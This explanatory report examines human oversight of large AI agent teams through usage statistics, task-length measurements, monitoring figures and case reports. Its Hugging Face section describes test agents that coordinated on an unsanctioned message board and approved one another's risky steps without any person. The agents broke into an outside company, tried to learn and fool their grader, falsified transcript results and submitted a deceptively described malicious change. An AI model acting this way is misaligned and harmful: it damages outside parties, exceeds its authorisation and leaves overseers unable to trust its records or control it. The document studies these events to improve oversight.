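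On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do, which approach to take and when the work was finished. They made 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Claude took about eight actions per prompt when users made most of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions.

People were therefore still setting most objectives, but a simple count gives every decision the same weight. The refund supervisor could decide to refuse returns after 30 days, which would count as planning, and let the agents choose how to calculate the date. That choice might count as execution, but it determines whether the customer with the kettle gets a refund.

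The average turn produced 2,400 words, and a typical session had about four turns. Reading one turn would take about ten minutes, and reading a whole session about 40 minutes. Most users probably read only part of the output, so their ability to recognise a problem matters more.

Claude rated how much each user seemed to know about the task, regardless of job title. An accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert if they knew exactly which rules a script should enforce.

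| Measure | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Actions by Claude per prompt | 5 | 12 |
| Words of output per prompt | 600 | 3,200 |
| Sessions in difficulty that still ended in verified success | 4% | 15% |

A session counts as a verified success if Claude judged it successful and the record contained firm evidence, such as passing tests. When sessions ran into difficulty, 19% of novices' sessions failed without producing any code, compared with 5–7% of everyone else's. Most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels. Among sessions that produced code, 34% of those with people in software jobs were verified successes, only slightly more than the 29% for other people.

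These results support giving oversight to people who know the subject, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. They probably overstate the effect of knowledge, though, because one sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user. A user can look more expert just because the session went well. Anthropic compared sessions of similar type and value, which rules out some other explanations but not this one.

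The study also leaves out sessions that run without a person taking part, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity and which would include most AI-first orchestration. Only about 5% of the interactive sessions were mainly about testing code or orchestrating agents and automated processes, so the 70% and 20% figures are much better evidence about one person working with one agent than about one person supervising a team of agents.

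### Task lengths of up to 27 hours

The February study compared how long Claude worked in practice with the length of task it could complete in tests. The research organisation METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, succeeding half the time. In practice, the 99.9th percentile of turn length was then about 42 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November public models had reached up to 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks with checkable answers, and that this figure was doubling about every 3.6 months.

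METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this figure, called a time horizon, measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs, and that agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The time horizon is therefore not how long an agent can run alone. At five times human speed, an agent would finish a 27-hour task in under five and a half hours. A supervisor cannot use 27 hours as the neglect time in the fan-out formula, because the agent would finish much earlier and might go wrong at any point before that.

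GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, meaning that its average success rate on tasks of roughly that length was 50%. It always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A supervisor who knew which tasks GPT-5 always completed could leave it alone on those and watch the others closely, but the time horizon doesn't show which tasks they are.

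Two reanalyses support the upward trend but show how uncertain the exact lengths are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every alternative method. However, a systematic error in the human completion times as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that raising a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

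For oversight, the kind of task matters more than its exact length. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises a test in which METR asked models to design new evaluations, none of which its staff considered useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Agents can therefore work for longer without help where a program can check the answer, but work that depends on judgement still needs a person who can recognise a poor result.

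Work inside companies is closer to the second kind. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They passed 79% of tasks that involved checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a trained model. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such company data with task lengths estimated from benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as the task lengths in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

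Naam uses the gap to criticise forecasts of rapid progress, but capabilities are still growing quickly, and tasks differ between companies and benchmarks. A company deciding how long to let its agents work unsupervised would learn more from a sample of its own completed work than from either number.

### Work that AI leads

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this share as one of three ways for the public to follow progress inside AI companies, along with how well people oversee agents and how the company divides its computing power.

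Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works entirely without people. AI "leads" at AL4, where it can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. None of the work was at AL5, and more than 90% involved at least close collaboration between people and AI.

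To produce the estimate, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had automated it. Models from the same family therefore did the work, described it and rated its autonomy. Anthropic's staff could have rated a random sample to check whether the model's ratings were too high or too low.

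A sharp rise can also occur when many tasks cross a threshold at about the same time. If people used to make a few choices in each task and now make almost none, the task is reclassified from collaboration to AI-led, although the work may have changed only a little. The figure still matters for oversight because AL4 is close to AI-first orchestration. At that level, people no longer notice problems while doing the work and have to find them by supervising it.

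According to the same report, Anthropic's systems examined more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000. Other monitors reviewed work after agents had finished it and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. People reviewed the roughly 50 flagged transcripts with the highest priority.

People read about 50 of the 100,000 flagged transcripts, or one in 2,000. If the monitors rank problems well, that may be enough to catch the most serious ones. But a misunderstanding that no monitor flags would not appear in any of the 100,000. Anthropic's low blocking rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how many dangerous actions the monitors missed.

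OpenAI described a similar division of work in *Research acceleration* (2026). It reported in September that its agents could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher several days. Researchers often run several sessions at once, but people still set priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. At both companies, people still make the largest decisions, while agents do more of the work that informs those decisions.

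### What practitioners and workers report

Most organisations have been more cautious than Anthropic and OpenAI, which employ some of the most experienced users of agents. Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 practitioners for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) and studied 20 deployments in more detail. They found that 68% of the agents in production carried out at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% of teams relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

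How strict the ten-step limit is depends on the task, and counting steps works best when no single step does much harm. A refund worker could take six steps to read a message, look up the order, apply the rule, refuse the refund, send the reply and save a note. It could therefore send a customer a wrong refusal and mislead its teammates well before reaching the limit, when a person would step in.

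The respondents also chose to take part, so they may be more successful or more careful than other teams. The survey dates from 2025, before agents could handle many of the tasks they complete now. It is useful for understanding how companies began using agents, but it is weak evidence of how long their agents run at the end of 2026.

People who build agents may want a different arrangement from those who work alongside them. For *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), Shao and colleagues asked 1,500 workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks, and asked AI experts what the technology could do. Their scale of human agency runs from H1, where AI does the task alone, through H3, an equal partnership, to H5, where the task depends on continuous human involvement.

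H3 was the level workers most often wanted in 45% of the occupations. In nearly half of the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts considered necessary, but they also favoured automating 46% of the tasks. Many workers evidently want to hand over some tasks and share others. This fits the proposal by Tomašev and colleagues to vary oversight with the task better than a general choice between AI-first and human-guided orchestration does.

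However, workers' preferences are not evidence of good oversight. A worker may want an equal partnership because they know of mistakes an expert would overlook, or because they enjoy the work or fear losing their job. They might also change their minds after using an agent for several months, as Claude Code users did when they turned off approval requests.

### What developers disclose

Companies that buy agents depend on what developers reveal about them. For the *2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer and colleagues examined 30 prominent agents using public information and correspondence with developers. They found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 agents and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself.

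Developers may have done more testing than they published, so the index measures openness rather than safety. But buyers have only the published information to go on. The refund shop might learn from the developer's documents that it can set a limit for human approval, but not how often the agent recognises an unclear rule or how many supervisors notice when it misses one.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology warns in *When AI Builds AI* that public knowledge about the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies. Each company chooses what usage to measure and when to publish the data, and one that saw oversight getting worse would have little reason to say so.

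Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company, with access to its data and internal processes. They could draw a random sample of sessions and judge the work in each, including sessions that nobody interrupted and no monitor flagged. That would show how often people stepped in for a good reason and how many faults they let through.

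## Case reports of large agent teams

Few agent teams are large enough to test the limits of oversight, so the best evidence on them comes from reports on single runs, not from averages over thousands of sessions. These reports are easiest to compare by asking who set the objective, what the agents decided, what people could see, when anyone noticed trouble, and how the result was checked.

### Ten thousand agents and one proof

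The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a group of about 10,000 agents proved that it can.

People chose the problem. On 1 September, OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. They set a new internal model to work on all the ones still open and some other problems. For Navier–Stokes, they asked some groups of agents to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down.

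OpenAI staff also steered the work more than Mollick's account of a single redirection suggests. In roughly 50 hours, nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. Staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was within reach, so they moved agents to it from other problems and gave them the new solution. During the run, they switched the agents to a further trained version of the model. They also used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others. The group that found the proof had received this kind of guidance. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, which fits this account.

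The agents produced about 130 billion tokens in 88 hours, which would take one person almost 800 years to read, so staff depended on summaries written by another AI, Codex. If Codex left out a good idea, the team might have taken longer or failed, but the omission could not have made a wrong proof look right.

That is because the final check did not depend on the summaries. GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a program verifies every logical step. People still had to check that the Lean statement matched the original problem, but they could compare it with an official version mathematicians had written in 2000.

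A dispute over credit followed. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on related problems and had put their drafts into Codex. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes Buckmaster as saying that he asked OpenAI whether it had trained its model on those sessions and received no answer. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped to improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

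*OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that no evidence proves the model was trained on the pair's private work. OpenAI notes that the proofs differ significantly. Lean cannot help with this dispute because it accepts any valid proof, wherever the ideas came from. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Axios, 2026) raises a wider problem of trust, since researchers need to know whether they can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work.

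### A machine check before a human one

In early November 2026, the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The result means that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than a classical computer needs. According to *The Quantum Insider*, the company's research system used an unreleased Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day of a run. As with Navier–Stokes, people had stated the exact question long before the system started.

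The proof has a Lean certificate. Scott Aaronson, one of the two computer scientists who gave the conjecture its name, reported on his blog that experts had also read and understood the proof. Their reading helps confirm that the theorem means what people hoped it meant and lets other researchers use the proof's ideas, though it adds little to the certainty that each step is valid.

The order of the checks saved human attention because experts could concentrate on a finished proof they already knew to be valid, instead of following three days of attempts.

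### Sixteen agents and a compiler

In February 2026, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. The agents wrote about 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000. The compiler could build the core of the Linux operating system for three types of processor.

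Carlini set the objective and designed the tests but did not appoint an orchestrator. Each agent chose the task that seemed most useful next and claimed it by leaving a file in a shared folder. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini added automatic checks for each change. When the agents began compiling Linux, they all ran into the same fault and overwrote one another's repairs. Carlini then had GCC, an established compiler, build most of the files so that each agent could look for faults in a different part.

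In both cases, a person noticed that the team had stopped making progress and changed the conditions of the work rather than fixing the code directly. Such supervision is efficient but depends heavily on the tests. Carlini warned that agents will solve the wrong problem if the tests are flawed, and that passing tests can make unfinished work look complete. The compiler still needed GCC for one step in starting Linux on some machines, and its programs were less efficient than those GCC produced with all optimisation turned off.

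### How far success depended on machine checks

All of these teams needed an automatic check to work this way, but the checks differ in strength. Lean verifies every step of a proof, while a test suite covers only the cases someone thought to include, so a compiler can pass thousands of tests and still mistranslate an unusual program.

Failed attempts also did little harm. An agent that spent ten hours on a false lemma wasted computing power, but the error had no further effect once the proof failed. When a refund agent wrongly refuses a request, however, it has already turned the customer away by the time anyone checks. The shop could let its agents organise themselves more freely if it held all refusals until a final check, but customers would wait longer, and someone would still have to decide beforehand what "30 days" means.

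### An agent as the shop's manager

Running a business is a less precise objective than proving a theorem. In Anthropic's Project Vend, an AI agent called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's offices. *Project Vend: Phase two* (December 2025) describes what happened when Anthropic gave Claudius a manager, another agent called Seymour Cash. People at Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs set the overall aim of making money, while Seymour Cash set targets and decided whether to approve Claudius's requests. Staff were also the customers, so they could see the prices, the stock and many of the conversations.

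Under the manager, Seymour Cash, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Seymour Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which lost the shop money too. The shop started to make money, but Anthropic suggested this may have been in spite of the manager. Making Claudius follow procedures, such as researching prices and delivery times before quoting them, seems to have helped more.

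In one case, an employee proposed a contract to buy onions at a fixed price months ahead. Both agents liked the idea until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. Adding a manager had not supplied the missing knowledge, and the employee caught the problem only because staff could see the negotiation.

This was a small experiment with models now about a year old, and some employees were trying to trick the agents. But it resembles the refund team more than a mathematical proof does. A manager who looked only at discounts would have concluded that supervision was working, even though much of the generosity had moved to refunds and credits.

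### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. No person had told them to. There are two detailed accounts of their behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accompanies a longer technical report.

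OpenAI had given each agent a task from a test called ExploitGym. The agent had to use a specified software weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, and was told not to use any other method. Each agent was supposed to work alone. But many tasks had no solution, because the specified weakness could not lead to the flag. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

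Tens of thousands of agents started work. About 1,200 of them found an unsanctioned message board that one agent had created on a shared internal service. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

### How the agents organised themselves

The group had no official orchestrator, but one emerged when an agent with an unusually large computing budget took over another agent's notes and began assigning work. METR estimates that this agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had at some point received work that could be traced back to it. Other agents later took over coordinating the attack.

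The agents also invented their own approval process, with messages such as HOLD and VETO. In one case, an agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. None did, so it went ahead. OpenAI describes another agent that hesitated because it had no authority to run code on an outside company's systems. A different agent then wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline, and the hesitating agent treated this as authorisation.

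None of the approvals in such a record came from a person. Agents escalated decisions to other agents, which had no authority to approve them. A supervisor who glanced at the record might still have taken its assignments, owners, holds and approvals as signs of a well-run team.

Participation spread quickly, as cheating did in Vaid's experiments. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. Some refused, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a website that explains METR's findings, reports that three agents considered warning a person, but METR found no evidence that any of them tried.

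### What the agents seemed to want

Within a few hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags. They carried on because they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a grader would also check how they had obtained the flags. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this grader worked so that they could fool it, and less to steal answers.

OpenAI emphasizes agents' online searches for solutions more, but agrees that concerns about the grader kept many of them going. The difference matters because an agent looking only for an answer should stop once it has one, while an agent that also needs the answer to look legitimate may then tamper with the records of its work.

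OpenAI's version of the grader did not check how agents had obtained the flag. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

Like the mathematical successes, ExploitGym had a result that a program could check, but its agents also tried to defeat the check. An agent cannot get Lean to accept an invalid proof by reading about how Lean works, unless Lean has an exploitable fault. An automatic check supports greater autonomy only if agents cannot tamper with it and have an acceptable way to report that a task is impossible. OpenAI is now training its models to recognise broken tasks, ask for clarification or stop.

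### What people knew, and when

OpenAI's technical report makes it possible to compare what the agents did with what its staff knew at the time:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and used the internet without permission | An internal team at OpenAI noticed both |
| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's research network | An alert led responders to the test and its message board, and on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run |
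| 4–6 July | Overloaded a shared internal service until it failed | Responders found that someone had taken administrator control, made repairs and rebuilt the service, which erased the board |
| 7–8 July | Set up a new board | OpenAI had restarted its cybersecurity tests |
| 10–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | Continued to target OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether it had affected OpenAI's data |
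| 19 July | Gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert about unusual activity led to an investigation, and staff began stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | – | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, told Hugging Face and disclosed its involvement |

The main break-in at Hugging Face happened on 11 July, and OpenAI took nine days to connect it with its own agents. By then, nearly eight weeks had passed since OpenAI staff first saw agents using a message board. Even the alert on 19 July was about activity inside OpenAI's systems, not the attack.

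People therefore had warnings and the power to stop the runs, but they did not connect the warnings or recognise how serious they were. The leaders of the response on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although another team had seen one in May. They treated the incident as a security fault and repaired it well enough to restart the tests. But the agents still had the same impossible tasks, and they found another way to communicate within about two days.

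OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, though OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for. The events of 27 June also show that an alert is not enough, because the people who received one traced it to the right test and still let the run continue.

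For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Previously, a run could continue until someone found a reason to stop it. The new rule may interrupt more harmless runs, but it is probably a better default when agents can do serious damage in a few hours.

### The record that investigators had to read

Human oversight was also difficult when reconstructing the incident. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They had to leave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Those agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and often failed to highlight the most important findings.

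One agent in the incident submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent description. The agent analysing the transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent suggested that the concern was overstated because other agents had approved the change. The investigators saw no sign that the analysis agents were lying, but could not rule it out.

The transcripts were not completely reliable either, since at least 96 of them contained actions whose results the agents had deliberately falsified. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, notes that all the falsifications the team found were small, obvious tests, and that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people. The agents expected an automatic grader to read the transcripts. But a person who later relies on them could still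 be misled, so a supervisor needs at least one record that the agents cannot change.

These limits affect some findings more than others. The message board and the break-in are beyond serious doubt, since OpenAI, METR and Hugging Face had separate evidence of the attack. The agents' motive is less certain because it is inferred from their written reasoning. METR had no remit to assess OpenAI's safeguards or response, so the timeline of what staff knew comes mostly from OpenAI.

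### OpenAI's and California's accounts of responsibility

OpenAI accepts that the incident "should never have occurred" and calls it a "warning shot". It blames misaligned models, impossible tasks, missing safeguards and weaknesses in how it relayed early signs of trouble. In hindsight, it believes it should have responded sooner to some of those signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is more critical, treating the technical report as evidence that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

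On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for misleading and endangering the public. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports the state's claim that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because of poor security practices. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), the state considers the company's conduct a public nuisance and wants a judge to order changes. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has identified, and pointed to the reports and safeguards it has produced since July.

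California and OpenAI agree on much of what happened but disagree about what OpenAI should have expected. California has a reasonable case, based on the timeline, that OpenAI staff knew agents were communicating and reaching the internet without permission. It is harder to judge whether staff should also have foreseen an attack on another company. OpenAI's later investigation found that agents had used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials as early as May, but this supports California's claim only if someone at OpenAI knew about it before July.

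Both accounts hold the organisation responsible, and this seems right. The on-call staff who advised against stopping the run on 27 June were at risk of taking the blame, as the "moral crumple zone" that Tomašev and colleagues describe. They had to judge one alert without clear rules for stopping a run, and the people who had seen the earlier signs were on another team. Davenport sees incidents like this as a reason to ban large swarms. The timeline suggests a narrower first step of giving someone the duty to collect warnings and the authority to act on them.

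### How often such runs succeed or fail

Case reports can prove that something is possible and show the order in which it happened, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens. The 700 agents that joined the attack were more than half of those on the message board, but METR's data include only agents that had used the board. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, 700 would be 3.5% of them. Neither figure predicts what another team would do, because the agents influenced one another and many had tasks they could not complete.

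Success rates are even harder to estimate from published successes, because companies choose which ones to announce. OpenAI had tried all the open Millennium Prize Problems, and if every attempt had failed, it would have had little reason to publish a report. Only about 130 billion of the 300 billion tokens its agents produced went into Navier–Stokes. The rest went into other problems, including the successful work on fluids without viscosity. Few companies could afford to repeat the experiment, since Axios reports that the solution cost millions of dollars.

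Failures are more likely to become public when they harm someone outside the company. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. If so, a count of public incidents would miss about two thirds of them.

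Security tests also differ from office work. OpenAI had asked the agents to hack software, turned off safeguards that its customers' agents have, and given some agents enough computing power to run for days. When OpenAI later repeated the tests with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100, so a team of agents handling refunds is much less likely to break into another company.

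The unauthorised communication began with more ordinary tasks. In May, during training, an agent could not finish a spreadsheet because it had no access to the linked files. Four days later, another agent needed a missing scientific file and left a note asking whether others had it. OpenAI traces the first message board to notes like this one. An office agent could easily face the same situation if someone forgets to attach a document, so the mildest form of unauthorised communication may be much more common than the attack.

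The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents at major AI companies and wants developers to log them systematically, with independent researchers investigating or reviewing the most serious. Estimating how often supervisors make the wrong decision would also require logging alerts after which staff let a run continue and nothing went wrong.
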